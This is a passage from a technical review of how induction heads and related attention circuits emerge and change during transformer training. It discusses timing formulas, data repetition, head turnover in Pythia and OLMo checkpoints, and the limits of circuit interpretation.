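The predicted and observed numbers of tokens have a correlation of 0.986. This somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because both numbers include the tokens per update, which are known in advance and range from about 500 to 2 million. A harder test is to fit the formula to 28 of the models and predict the number of updates for the other seven. In five such tests, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variance.

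Aoyama and colleagues repeated six configurations with two more random seeds. The results varied by only about 2–16% between seeds:

| Batch size | Context size | Updates, from the formula | Updates, average of three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

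The formula gets the scale right but overstates the benefit of the largest context and batch sizes. Increasing the context size from 1,024 to 2,048 reduced the number of updates needed by 11%, compared with a predicted 35%. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 reduced it by 16%, compared with a predicted 40%. This may be partly because larger batches help by making the gradient less noisy, and beyond some size there is little noise left to remove. The formula may therefore predict emergence too early for models trained with even larger batches.

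Induction heads that form earlier also don't guarantee a better model. At a context size of 1,024, a batch size of 64 gave the lowest final loss, although larger batches produced induction heads after fewer updates.

Model size had no significant effect on when induction heads appeared. Its estimated exponent was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.125. Between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, that interval allows a difference of almost a factor of two in either direction. Also, all the models above 350 million parameters were Pythia models with the same batch and context sizes.

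### Why published dates differ

Batch size, measured in tokens per update, explains much of the variation in when induction heads are reported to appear. Olsson and colleagues used about a million tokens per update and placed the phase change at billions of tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox varied the batch size in their earlier paper and found that induction heads appeared after anywhere from 64 million to 2 billion tokens.

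The measured time also depends on how emergence is defined. Suppose a score stays at zero until update 400 and then rises steadily until update 1,000. The first bend is at 400, but the score reaches half its final value at 700. Aoyama and Wilcox used a threshold of this kind, while the work on syntax in BERT looked for the sharpest bend.

The choice of measure can make an even bigger difference. Aoyama and colleagues also fitted their formula to models' accuracy at completing repeated random sequences. For a batch size of 16 and a context size of 1,024, that version gives about 9,200 updates, more than three times as many as the version for prefix matching. Accuracy improves only once the correct token is the model's top prediction, so it doesn't reflect earlier progress.

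The two-layer model of Hoogland and colleagues used a batch size of 100 and a context size of 1,024. The formula predicts about 1,400 updates for these values, but the model's induction stage began at step 8,500. The model had no MLP layers, a much smaller vocabulary and a constant learning rate, and the formula includes none of these factors. The constant 13.26 must partly reflect the GPT-2 training setup, so we should not expect it to hold for every transformer.

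Very small models may also be slower. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, retrained the four smallest Pythia models with more frequent checkpoints than the public releases. They tracked one strong induction head in each model until its score reached about 0.4 to 0.5. This took roughly 2,000 steps with 14 million parameters, 1,200 with 31 million, 1,000 with 70 million and 800 with 160 million. A slower rise after the same first bend could explain some of this, but the smallest model's score did not start to rise until after step 1,000, while the formula predicts step 390 for all four models. Aoyama and colleagues used Pythia models with at least 70 million parameters, so they would have missed most of this effect.

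### How often pairs repeat, and how reliably

Larger batches and longer contexts both made induction heads appear after fewer updates, but only longer contexts consistently made the curves rise more steeply. This may be because longer contexts contain more repeated pairs of tokens. Induction does little to improve a model's predictions if pairs rarely repeat within its training sequences.

To study repetition separately, Aoyama and colleagues selected passages of web text so that a chosen share contained at least one repeated pair, and kept the batch and context sizes fixed. More repetition made the rise steeper and the final score higher. When only 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed. Induction heads tended to emerge earlier with more repetition (a rank correlation of −0.64). This trend was not significant, but there were too few runs to rule out a real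 effect.

They then separated two aspects of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. If $c(w)$ and $c(b)$ are the numbers of times that token $w$ and pair $b$ occur in a sequence of length $|s|$, then

$$\text{frequency}=\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_w \max(c(w)-1,0),\qquad \text{reliability}=\frac{\sum_b \max(c(b)-1,0)}{\sum_w \max(c(w)-1,0)}$$

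In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens have occurred before, so the frequency is 0.4. Two pairs, A B and E F, occur a second time, so the reliability is 2/4, or 0.5.

The researchers trained 60 two-layer models on artificial text with different combinations of the two values. They generated the text from the bigram statistics of web text and imposed the chosen frequency and reliability on the second half of each 64-token sequence. Induction heads formed only if both were high enough. The fitted boundary, where the best head has a predicted prefix-matching score of 0.5, is

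$$\text{reliability}=0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

The required reliability is 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01, 0.37 at 0.1 and 0.20 at 0.5. Reliability matters more than the number of repeated pairs. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, but not at a frequency of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.1, even though 3% of tokens complete a repeated pair in both cases.

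This boundary does not hold for averages over real text. In 64-token passages of the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability is 0.07, far below the boundary of 0.30. In 1,024-token passages, the average reliability is 0.14, still below the boundary of 0.21. Models trained on this text nevertheless formed induction heads at both context sizes. A likely reason is that every token in the artificial text has the same rates, while tokens in real text differ. A name may be followed by the same surname every time, while "the" is followed by many different words, so the average can be low even though induction works very well for some tokens.

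The corpus and the tokenizer also affect repetition. With GPT-2's tokenizer and 1,024-token passages, the average reliability is 0.54 in the Pile, about four times as high as in the web text. A smaller vocabulary generally raises frequency, because it splits more words into pieces that recur. The researchers did not test how much these differences shift the point at which induction heads appear.

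In a final set of experiments, they trained models on nine artificial languages. The languages differed in whether the next token depended on the current one, whether tokens fell into categories with similar continuations, and how common the different tokens were. The results depended on the imposed repetition:

- With frequency and reliability both at 0.9, strong prefix matching developed in every language where the next token depended on the current one, and in none of the others.
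- With both at 0.1, it developed in no language.
- With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, near the boundary, it developed only in the language that had dependence between tokens, categories and a Zipfian distribution, in which a few tokens are very common and most are rare, as in natural language.

Despite the first result, induction heads may not require corpus bigram statistics. In some highly repetitive languages without these statistics, models still learned to copy and had heads that raised the right token's logit, although prefix-matching scores stayed low. Aoyama and colleagues don't know how these heads work. Languages without dependence between tokens were also much harder to predict apart from the imposed repetition, so they differed from the others in more than one way.

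### Influential samples are spread evenly over training

A sudden change could have a sudden cause, such as an unusually repetitive batch. To look for one, Chen, Luo and Pan estimated how much each training sample contributed to a particular head. They used influence functions, which approximate what would happen if a sample $z$ had slightly more weight in the loss:

$$I(z)=-\,\nabla f^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z)$$

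Here $\ell(z)$ is the loss on the sample, and $f$ measures how strongly the head raises the logit of the correct token in repeated random sequences. $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. The gradients cover only the head's own weights, so the estimate leaves out effects through other parts of the network, such as a previous-token head.

The most influential samples were highly repetitive. They included XML, LaTeX, computer code, database entries and meaningless repeated strings. The top 10% accounted for up to half of the total positive influence.

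The researchers then retrained the models to check the estimates. Removing the most influential samples, at most about 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the induction heads, and duplicating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating random samples had little effect. Repetition alone doesn't explain the difference, because control samples matched for repeated pairs and triples, entropy and subject area had a smaller effect than the influential samples.

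The in-context learning score rose and fell with the strength of the induction heads. Chen, Luo and Pan present this as causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning, but removing repetitive text also reduces how much a model is trained to copy by other means.

The researchers found that influential samples were spread evenly over the period they studied, with no burst before the phase change. Influential samples from one part of the period also worked in another. In Pythia-14M, the researchers replaced influential samples at steps 1,400–1,500 with influential ones from earlier or later steps, and all of these replacements did better than random ones. When they randomly masked 95% of the samples, so that those samples did not affect the weights, the induction score still rose substantially.

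The timing formula makes the masking result less surprising. Masking 95% of a batch of 1,024 leaves about 51 samples, and the formula predicts that induction heads take only about three times as many updates to appear with a batch that small. The model had also trained on full batches before the masking began.

Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that progress towards an induction head accumulates steadily and that the phase change happens once the model has read enough tokens. The number of tokens needed depends on the configuration, since the timing formula gives 46 million for one and 0.8 billion for another. The timing also depends on how the tokens are divided into updates.

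### How steady progress becomes a sudden change

Steady progress can produce a sudden improvement if several parts have to work together. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues identified these parts in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) by training two-layer transformers without MLP layers on a small image task. Each sequence contained two labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by another image of one of the two characters. The labels were assigned randomly in each sequence, so the model had to find the matching image and copy its label. For a long time, it divided its probability evenly between the two labels and was right half the time. Then its accuracy rose quickly to 99.99%.

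Singh and colleagues repeated the training with parts of the circuit "clamped", or forced to produce the correct intermediate results from the start, while the other parts still had to learn. When they clamped everything except the copying of the label, the loss fell smoothly from the beginning, but when they clamped only the previous-token head's attention pattern, the loss still plateaued and then dropped suddenly. By trying different combinations, they found three parts that each learn more or less smoothly on their own: the previous-token head, the induction head's matching of queries to keys, and its copying of the label.

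They used a simple model to show why these parts produce a sudden change together. Reduced to one number per part, with a target of 1, its loss is

$$L=\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$$

The gradient for $a$ is proportional to $bc$, so $a$ grows slowly while $b$ and $c$ are small. Suppose all three start at 0.1 and grow together. They take 7.6 units of time to reach 0.4, during which the loss falls only from 0.499 to 0.438. They reach 0.8 after only 1.6 more units, and the loss falls to 0.119. If $b$ and $c$ are instead clamped at 1, $a$ grows quickly from the start and there is no plateau.

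The time each part takes to learn also depends on different properties of the data. Adding more kinds of character slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding more labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the complete circuit. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could similarly delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder.

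The number of heads also affected when models learned the task. Models with one active head in the second layer learned it later than models with eight. Pythia-14M has only four heads per layer and Pythia-160M has twelve, which might be one reason the smaller model formed its induction head later.

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, calculated the length of such a delay for a single attention layer. The layer receives $T$ random vectors with $d$ dimensions and has to output a fixed linear function of the last one. It must learn both the function and where to attend. Let $w$ measure how well it has learned the function, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the last position's attention score and the others' scores. Both start at zero. Early in training, they grow as

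$$\frac{dw}{dt}\approx\frac{1+\Delta}{\sqrt d\,T},\qquad \frac{d\Delta}{dt}\approx\frac{w}{\sqrt d\,T}$$

At first, the relevant vector gets only $1/T$ of the attention, so $w$ grows slowly, and $\Delta$ can't grow until $w$ has begun to. After that, improvement in either the attention or the function speeds up learning of the other. The plateau lasts longer if the sequence is longer or the vectors have more dimensions.

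The softmax then makes the change look even more abrupt. With 512 positions, raising $\Delta$ from 0 to 3 increases the attention on the last position from 0.2% to about 4%. At $\Delta = 6$ the attention is 44%, and at $\Delta = 9$ it is 94%. The prefix-matching score is an average of attention weights, so it too can stay near zero while the attention scores rise steadily.

None of this shows whether the phase change is truly discontinuous or only very fast. Lavie and colleagues point out that even an exact formula for the time it takes would be compatible with both.

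### When a longer context causes a delay

Zucchet and colleagues also trained transformers on a recall task much like that of Muşat and colleagues, in which the model reads pairs of tokens and then has to complete one of them. The number of training steps needed to reach 5% accuracy was approximately

$$0.55\;N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\;N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25}$$

where $N_{\text{tokens}}$ is the size of the vocabulary and $N_{\text{pairs}}$ is the number of pairs in a sequence. Doubling the number of pairs made learning take almost five times as long. This is close to the fourfold increase that Muşat and colleagues derived, but it seems to contradict the finding that longer contexts make induction heads appear after fewer updates in language models.

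Aoyama and colleagues explain the difference through three effects of a longer context. It provides more tokens per update and, in natural text, more repeated pairs, both of which help, but it also makes the right token harder to find. In the recall task, only one position is useful however long the sequence is, so the third effect outweighs the other two. This may eventually happen in language models too. With a batch size of 128, some of the longest contexts (up to 4,096 tokens) seemed to delay emergence again, though the researchers are not sure that this is a general pattern or that harder retrieval is the cause.

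Repetition shortened the delay in the recall task. Models learned up to four times as fast when the relevant pair appeared several times in a sequence, and up to twice as fast when they had to recall certain tokens more often across the training data. Zucchet and colleagues tested the models on sequences without repetition, so the models had not merely learned to exploit the repeats. But with too much repetition, models could do well in training by choosing the most frequent answer in the sequence, which fails when each pair appears only once.

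These speed-ups are larger than the effect of repetition on the emergence point in web text, which was not significant. Part of the difference may come from how emergence is defined. If accuracy starts rising at the same time but rises more steeply, it reaches 5% sooner, while the first bend in the curve does not move.

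## What happens to induction heads later in training

A head that becomes an induction head early in training may later lose that role to other heads. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) measured every attention head at eight to ten checkpoints of three language models. Induction heads appeared within roughly the first 2% of training, but the first and final sets overlapped by only about a third.

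| Model | Attention heads | Training tokens | Earliest checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 300 billion | 2 million tokens |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 3.0 trillion | 2 billion tokens |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | 5.1 trillion | 20 billion tokens |

The OLMo models come from the research institute Ai2. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer contains many separate networks (64 here) and only a few of them process any given token. It has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token.

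### Screening every head

Xu's test sequences are 256 tokens long. Each contains a random pair A B somewhere in the middle and ends with a second A. An induction head should attend from this last token to B. Its selectivity is

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\text{attention to the target position}}{\text{attention to an average other position}}$$

Xu's selectivity score probably divides a head's attention to the target by its actual average attention to the other 255 positions. A head that puts a share $a$ of its attention on the target would then have a selectivity of $255a/(1-a)$, and the threshold of 50 for an induction head would correspond to about 16% of its attention. Xu writes the denominator as 1/255, the share each of the other positions would get if attention were uniform, but that would limit selectivity to 255, and Xu reports values of 585 and higher for some heads.

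The same method identifies heads that attend to the previous token, to an earlier copy of the current token, or to the first token of the sequence. A head needs a selectivity of 30 to belong to one of these classes and 100 to belong to the previous-token circuit.

The threshold of 50 comes from Pythia-410M. Xu's companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), reports that ablating all 11 heads above this threshold lowered the model's accuracy at predicting B from 3.7% to zero. In the three larger models, only three or four heads were above 50 at the end of training, and ablating them removed at least 94% of the accuracy. However, even before ablation, the models predicted B correctly only 1–5% of the time, so they rarely copy a random pair they have seen just once.

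### The first set and the final set

In Pythia 1B, five heads passed the threshold at 6 billion tokens and three passed at the end of training. Two heads were in both sets. The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of members they share divided by the number of different members they have in total:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}=\frac{2}{6}\approx 0.33$$

It was 0.33 in OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. Some of the heads that dropped out had been among the strongest. The selectivity of OLMoE's head 6:1 (head 1 in layer 6) was 156 at the first checkpoint and 1 at the last. Pythia's head 7:0 was not in the first set but had reached a selectivity of 113 by the end.

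OLMo's score is low because it gained induction heads during training, not because any dropped out. The first of its final three heads passed the threshold at 2 billion tokens, the second by 10 billion, and the third only at the last checkpoint. The evidence that models replace induction heads therefore comes from the other two models.

With so few heads, one borderline head can also change the similarity considerably. Pythia's head 5:7 fell from 164 to about the threshold of 50, and if it had stayed just above, the similarity would have been 3/6. Xu found that the similarity ranged from 0.2 to 0.5 for thresholds between 30 and 100. Each model also came from a single training run, and the amount of turnover may vary by chance between runs.

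Early induction heads also declined in the ordinary model that Şahin and colleagues trained, where many prefix-matching scores rose suddenly and then fell. Their work also suggests that a head's initial weights partly determine whether it becomes an induction head. When they took the model's layer-4 output at step 5,000, which contains information about previous tokens, and inserted it into the same model before any training, the highest prefix-matching score in the later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were also among the strongest at the end of training.

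Other kinds of head also change. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked the heads that Pythia models use to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". In Pythia-160M, head 4:6 began copying the correct name at about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The model's performance did not fall, because other heads took over.

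Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they measured how much of the performance depended on each connection in the circuit. Once the circuit had formed, each connection's share stayed fairly stable and was generally above 50%. The models thus seem to have kept the same algorithm while different heads carried it out.

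Changing the training data doesn't necessarily change which heads act as induction heads. Xu's companion paper describes a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model whose training data switched from one web corpus to another after 17,600 steps. The same five induction heads were above the threshold before the switch and 8,000 steps after it. However, the two corpora are similar, and training after the switch covered only about half a billion tokens.

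### Attention sinks spread later

Many heads in a finished model put much of their attention on the first token, even when that token has no relevant meaning. Researchers call this an attention sink. One reason is that a head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to attend to must still attend to something. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that sinks did not form in models of up to 1 billion parameters that used sigmoid attention without this constraint instead of softmax attention. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks are useful because they keep a model from mixing too much information between tokens.

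This table shows the first checkpoint, in billions of tokens, at which each of Xu's models reached each milestone. A head counts as a sink if its main target is the first token, with a selectivity of at least 30.

| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| 10% of heads are sinks | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| 30% of heads are sinks | 80 | 264 | 104 |
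| 50% of heads are sinks | 300 | 264 | 419 |
| 30 previous-token heads | 6 | 117 | 20 |

Xu concludes that sinks form after 10 to 20 times as many tokens as induction heads in the two OLMo models. The factor is 11 for OLMo and 21 for OLMoE when measured at the point where half of all heads are sinks. In OLMoE, it depends heavily on this threshold, falling to 5 at 30% and 2 at 10%. The OLMoE factors could also be underestimates, because the model already had induction heads at its earliest checkpoint. The result is clearer in OLMo, where the share of sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints. In Pythia, the first sinks and the first induction heads appeared at the same checkpoint, although most sinks came later.

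Xu says both OLMo models were trained on the web corpus DCLM and attributes the more gradual rise in OLMoE to its mixture-of-experts architecture. But Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) lists OLMo 1B's training data as Dolma, a different collection. The two models may also differ in their data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the architecture.

Unlike induction heads, heads that became sinks stayed sinks in all three models. In OLMo, for example, the number of heads above the threshold grew from 11 to 202.

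### Whether former induction heads still matter

Some of the heads that lost their induction pattern became sinks. Others became duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier copy of the current token instead of the token after it. Xu ablated both kinds to find out whether they still contributed to predicting B:

| Heads | Induction selectivity, early → final | Final role | Change in final accuracy (points) | z |
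|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, three former induction heads | above 50 → about 50 or lower | sinks | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| OLMoE 10:2 | 59 → 20 | sink | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| OLMoE 6:1 | 156 → 1 | duplicate-token head | −3.1 | −5.5 |
| OLMoE 3:15 | never above 1 | duplicate-token head throughout | −3.2 | −5.6 |

The z column gives the difference, in standard deviations, between each result and ablations of random heads in the same layers. A value near zero means the heads mattered no more than random ones.

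Ablating the three Pythia heads at 6 billion tokens lowered accuracy by 10.2 points, but ablating them at the end of training, after they had become sinks, had no such effect. By contrast, head 6:1 in OLMoE no longer attended to B at all, so a screen for induction heads would miss it, but it still accounted for about two thirds of the model's 4.8% accuracy.

Xu argues that head 6:1 moved to a different place in the same circuit, because finding the earlier copy of a token is one step of induction. The standard induction circuit doesn't use a duplicate-token head, but such a head could help by passing on the position of the earlier copy so that a later head can attend to the position after it. The ablations show that these heads matter but not how the model uses their output.

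The evidence for the two outcomes is also thin. Only OLMoE had induction heads that became duplicate-token heads, and each z value is based on only four to eight random ablations. Such controls can be very noisy. In the companion paper, ablating each of eight random sets of heads in Pythia 1B gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.3%, compared with 4.05% for the intact model.

Another problem with Xu's conclusion that the ability to do induction is stable while the heads change is that Pythia and OLMoE both became worse at this test. Ablation can't lower a model's accuracy by more than its original value, so Pythia must have scored above 10% at 6 billion tokens, compared with 4% at the end. The same reasoning applies to OLMoE, where ablating the heads that later declined had initially lowered accuracy by 10.3 points. The models may have learned that a single repetition among random tokens is weak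 evidence of a pattern, which would not make them worse at copying in ordinary text.

A head that acts as an attention sink on random tokens may be active on other text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head that is a sink on Wikipedia articles but not on computer code from GitHub. Similarly, the former induction heads in Pythia may still do something useful that Xu's test sequences don't require.

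### Previous-token heads in OLMo

Going by the milestones, the parts of OLMo's induction circuit seem to have formed in the wrong order. The standard induction head needs a previous-token head to find its target, but OLMo had three induction heads at 23 billion tokens and did not reach 30 previous-token heads until 117 billion.

However, the circuit needs only one previous-token head, and the 30-head milestone doesn't show when the first one appeared. Suppose a model has 2 previous-token heads at 10 billion tokens and 30 at 117 billion. It would reach the milestone at 117 billion, but an induction head could have been using one of the first two since 10 billion. Even at the end of training, OLMo had only nine heads in the stricter previous-token circuit. Ablating these nine lowered its accuracy at predicting B from 1% to zero, so induction in the finished model depends on them. Xu finds that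 this circuit forms within the first 2.1% of training in all three models, whereas OLMo reaches the 30-head milestone at 3.8%.

Averaging over many heads can reverse the apparent order in which types of head form, as it does for the GPT-2 model in the companion paper. Xu recorded when each head's output began to vary strongly with the text, a sign that the head has specialised. On average, this happened at step 840 for five induction heads and at step 1,556 for nine previous-token heads. But the earliest head of each kind specialised at step 800. The average for previous-token heads was later only because some of them formed as late as step 4,600.

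The checkpoint spacing adds more uncertainty. OLMo's checkpoints are at 2, 10, 23, 52 and 117 billion tokens, so an event dated to 23 billion could have happened any time after 10 billion. In Pythia, all the milestones for induction and previous-token heads fall between the main analysis's checkpoints at 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens. While checking the screen's noise level at a few other checkpoints, Xu found a head with an induction selectivity of 125 at 2.1 billion tokens. This agrees with other work on when induction heads appear in Pythia, but the main analysis would date the head to 6.3 billion.

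Xu's counts don't include a checkpoint at which an induction head works without an earlier layer supplying information about previous tokens. Such a checkpoint would be a real counterexample.

### From induction heads to function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot learning depends mostly on function-vector heads. They also studied when these heads develop, using eight checkpoints of each of their seven Pythia models. Induction scores rose sharply at around step 1,000, then levelled off or declined slightly. Function-vector scores began to rise only at around step 16,000 (34 billion tokens) and increased gradually until the end of training.

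Many of the final function-vector heads started out as induction heads. Their induction scores were at first about as high as those of the heads that stayed induction heads, then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function-vector head turn into an induction head. This is limited evidence that the change only goes one way, because induction heads form about 15,000 steps before function-vector heads, so a head would have had little opportunity to be a function-vector head first.

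They propose two possible explanations:

- Induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. The simpler mechanism gives the model a starting point, and the more effective one gradually replaces it.
- The heads combine induction with another mechanism. Their induction scores fall because their attention is increasingly divided between the two.

Yin and Steinhardt favour the first explanation. Ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores substantially reduced few-shot accuracy, whereas these heads should be unimportant if the combination is what matters. But some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training, which the first explanation doesn't account for. Şahin and colleagues' modified model also formed function-vector heads without the usual burst of induction heads, although a head may still develop through induction when induction is available.

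In the Pythia models, few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time as induction heads appeared, long before function-vector scores rose. This doesn't settle the question either, because some of the early improvement may come from copying answers that appear among the examples. In the ordinary model of Şahin and colleagues, excluding cases where the answer could be copied changed accuracy by an average of 4.7 percentage points over training, compared with 0.8 in the modified model.

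Xu's screen has no class for function-vector heads, so it could not have detected this change. It might even classify a function-vector head as a sink, because the random tokens it uses contain no examples of a task. Calculating function-vector scores for Pythia's three former induction heads would show whether they had stopped working or become function-vector heads.

Another kind of head, the retrieval head, retrieves information from the context and can become more common even later in training. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) examined 45 checkpoints of a model from the OLMo-2 family. The number of retrieval heads stayed at about 100 for the first 2 trillion tokens, then rose abruptly to between 300 and 449. This was a single training run, and the jump may depend on its data or learning-rate schedule.

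### A task that passes through three circuits

*Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses a small artificial task to study how a transformer learns to infer a rule from examples. Each sequence contains four items with their labels, followed by a fifth item that the model has to label. There are three possible rules, which label the 64 kinds of item differently. The fifth item is never among the examples, so the model can't copy its label. It has to work out which rule the examples follow and recall the item's label under that rule.

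A two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, followed by an MLP, went through three phases:

| Phase | Accuracy | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | attends to the fifth item | attends to the fifth item |
| 2 | about 75% | attends to the labels | attends to the fifth item |
| 3 | 100% | links each label to its item | attends to the linked labels |

In phase 1, the model predicts one of the labels that the item has in the three tasks without using the examples, much as a corpus bigram predictor uses only the current token. In phase 2, it also uses the labels in the examples, but not the items paired with them. In phase 3, the first layer acts as a previous-token head, and the model uses the complete examples.

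It may seem odd that labels help without their items. Minegishi and colleagues explained why with a simpler version that has two tasks, $K$ items and $K$ labels, and no label that belongs to the same item in both tasks. The model remembers two candidate labels for the fifth item. The correct one can't appear in the examples, because in the current task it belongs only to the fifth item. If one of the candidates does appear, the model can rule it out. The wrong candidate belongs to one of the other $K-1$ items, and four of these are in the examples, so this happens with probability $4/(K-1)$. Otherwise the model has to guess. Its accuracy is therefore

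$$\frac{4}{K-1}\cdot 1+\left(1-\frac{4}{K-1}\right)\cdot\frac12=\frac12+\frac{2}{K-1}$$

This gives 79% for 8 items, 63% for 16 and 56% for 32. Models that could use only the phase-2 attention pattern matched these values closely.

The formula also helps explain why some models skip a phase. With many items, the labels alone give almost no advantage, and in the original three-task version, models with 128 or 256 kinds of item went straight from phase 1 to phase 3. When the items varied so much that it was hard to memorise their labels, models skipped both earlier phases. The earlier circuits are evidently not needed for the last one to form. When the researchers restricted a model to the phase-3 attention pattern from the start, its accuracy rose to 100% in a single jump.

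The phase-2 circuit may also explain why language models often lose little accuracy in few-shot learning when the labels in their examples are shuffled. In the small transformer, accuracy on shuffled labels rose as this circuit formed.

These experiments show that the first step of the induction circuit, linking neighbouring tokens, can also serve a circuit that infers a task. The task gives the model nothing to copy, so the experiments don't show induction heads turning into function-vector heads.

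With two or more heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly, without three visible phases, but the attention patterns of individual heads still changed abruptly. In a model with two heads per layer, one pair of heads continued to ignore the examples. The other pair showed a pattern like phase 2's at around step 30,000 and eventually used the complete examples. A language model has many more heads, so its loss could hide similar changes.

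Minegishi and colleagues looked for the final circuit in GPT2-XL by giving it two labelled film reviews and a third without a label. Attention from the labels to their reviews was strongest in earlier layers, and attention from the end of the prompt to the labels was strongest in later layers. This matches the arrangement in the small transformer. However, they examined only the fully trained model and did not ablate any heads, so they could not tell when the pattern formed or whether GPT2-XL relies on it.

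## What learning order shows about the mechanism in a finished network

Two networks can compute the same outputs in different ways, and even detailed tests of a finished network may fit several accounts of how it works. Checkpoints saved during training provide further evidence, because a mechanism that depends on a certain part can't have worked before that part existed.

### Several explanations can fit one network

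In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough to check every possible circuit. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 sub-networks that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a sub-network as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, 536 interpretations fit a sub-network's activity, for a total of about 45,500 explanations across all the sub-networks.

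They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate results. To test a match, they replaced the neurons' values with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly and could be mapped onto the network in a total of 159 ways.

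When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits that differ by one spare connection count separately. But preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one interpretation either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits with the same function in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, which suggests that the problem extends beyond toy networks.

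Models that behave alike can also differ internally. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of neurons that carried the answer contained two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. In GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed, the answer to a sentence-completion task depended on two attention heads in some models and three in others.

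Input-output tests can be useless in such cases. He, Wu and colleagues built two small systems, one with feedback and one without, whose outputs after a fixed delay have the same probabilities for every input, so no number of tests at that delay can tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit, however, gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. The researchers also confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits in seven language models by intervening on attention heads. Finished networks can therefore settle many questions about mechanisms. But these claims are about how few heads can carry an answer, and the same heads could carry it under more than one algorithm.

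### Two ways to build an induction head

Induction heads are a good example, because there are two known ways for them to find their target. In the standard circuit, a previous-token head supplies the induction head's keys. Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, which they call pointer arithmetic. For the sequence A B C D A, it works like this:

1. At position 5, a duplicate-token head attends to position 1, which contains the same token.
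2. This head copies the position vector of position 1, rather than its token, into the residual stream at position 5.
3. A later head builds its query from the copied vector and shifts it one place forward, so that it matches position 2.
4. The later head attends to position 2 and raises the logit of the token there, B.

The two heads are joined by Q-composition. If the earlier copy is at position $m$, the part of the attention score for position $j$ that does the work is

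$$\big(W_{OV}^{\text{dup}}\,p_m\big)^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,p_j$$

where $p_m$ and $p_j$ are position vectors and $W_{OV}^{\text{dup}}$ is the copying matrix of the duplicate-token head. The score has to be highest at $j=m+1$. This is easy to arrange if the position vectors consist of pairs $(\cos\omega m,\ \sin\omega m)$ with different frequencies $\omega$. Rotating each pair by its angle $\omega$ turns the vector for position $m$ into the one for $m+1$, and a matrix can perform this rotation. The match with position $j$ is then the sum of $\cos\omega(m+1-j)$ over the frequencies, which peaks at $j=m+1$.

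In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024) point out that this mechanism resembles an established model of how people recall lists. In that model, a word brings back the context it appeared in, and that context cues the next word.

The position-based mechanism requires position vectors in the residual stream. GPT-2 puts them there, but the models that Olsson and colleagues trained do not, and neither do models with rotary position encoding, such as Pythia. These models would first have to reconstruct position from other information, so their architecture alone favours the standard circuit.

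The question is open for GPT-2, because both mechanisms produce the same prefix matching and copying, and the model has the parts needed for either. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes both previous-token heads and duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small, and the duplicate-token heads probably copy positions. A blog post, *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2*, reports three heads in the first layer that attend to earlier copies of the current token.

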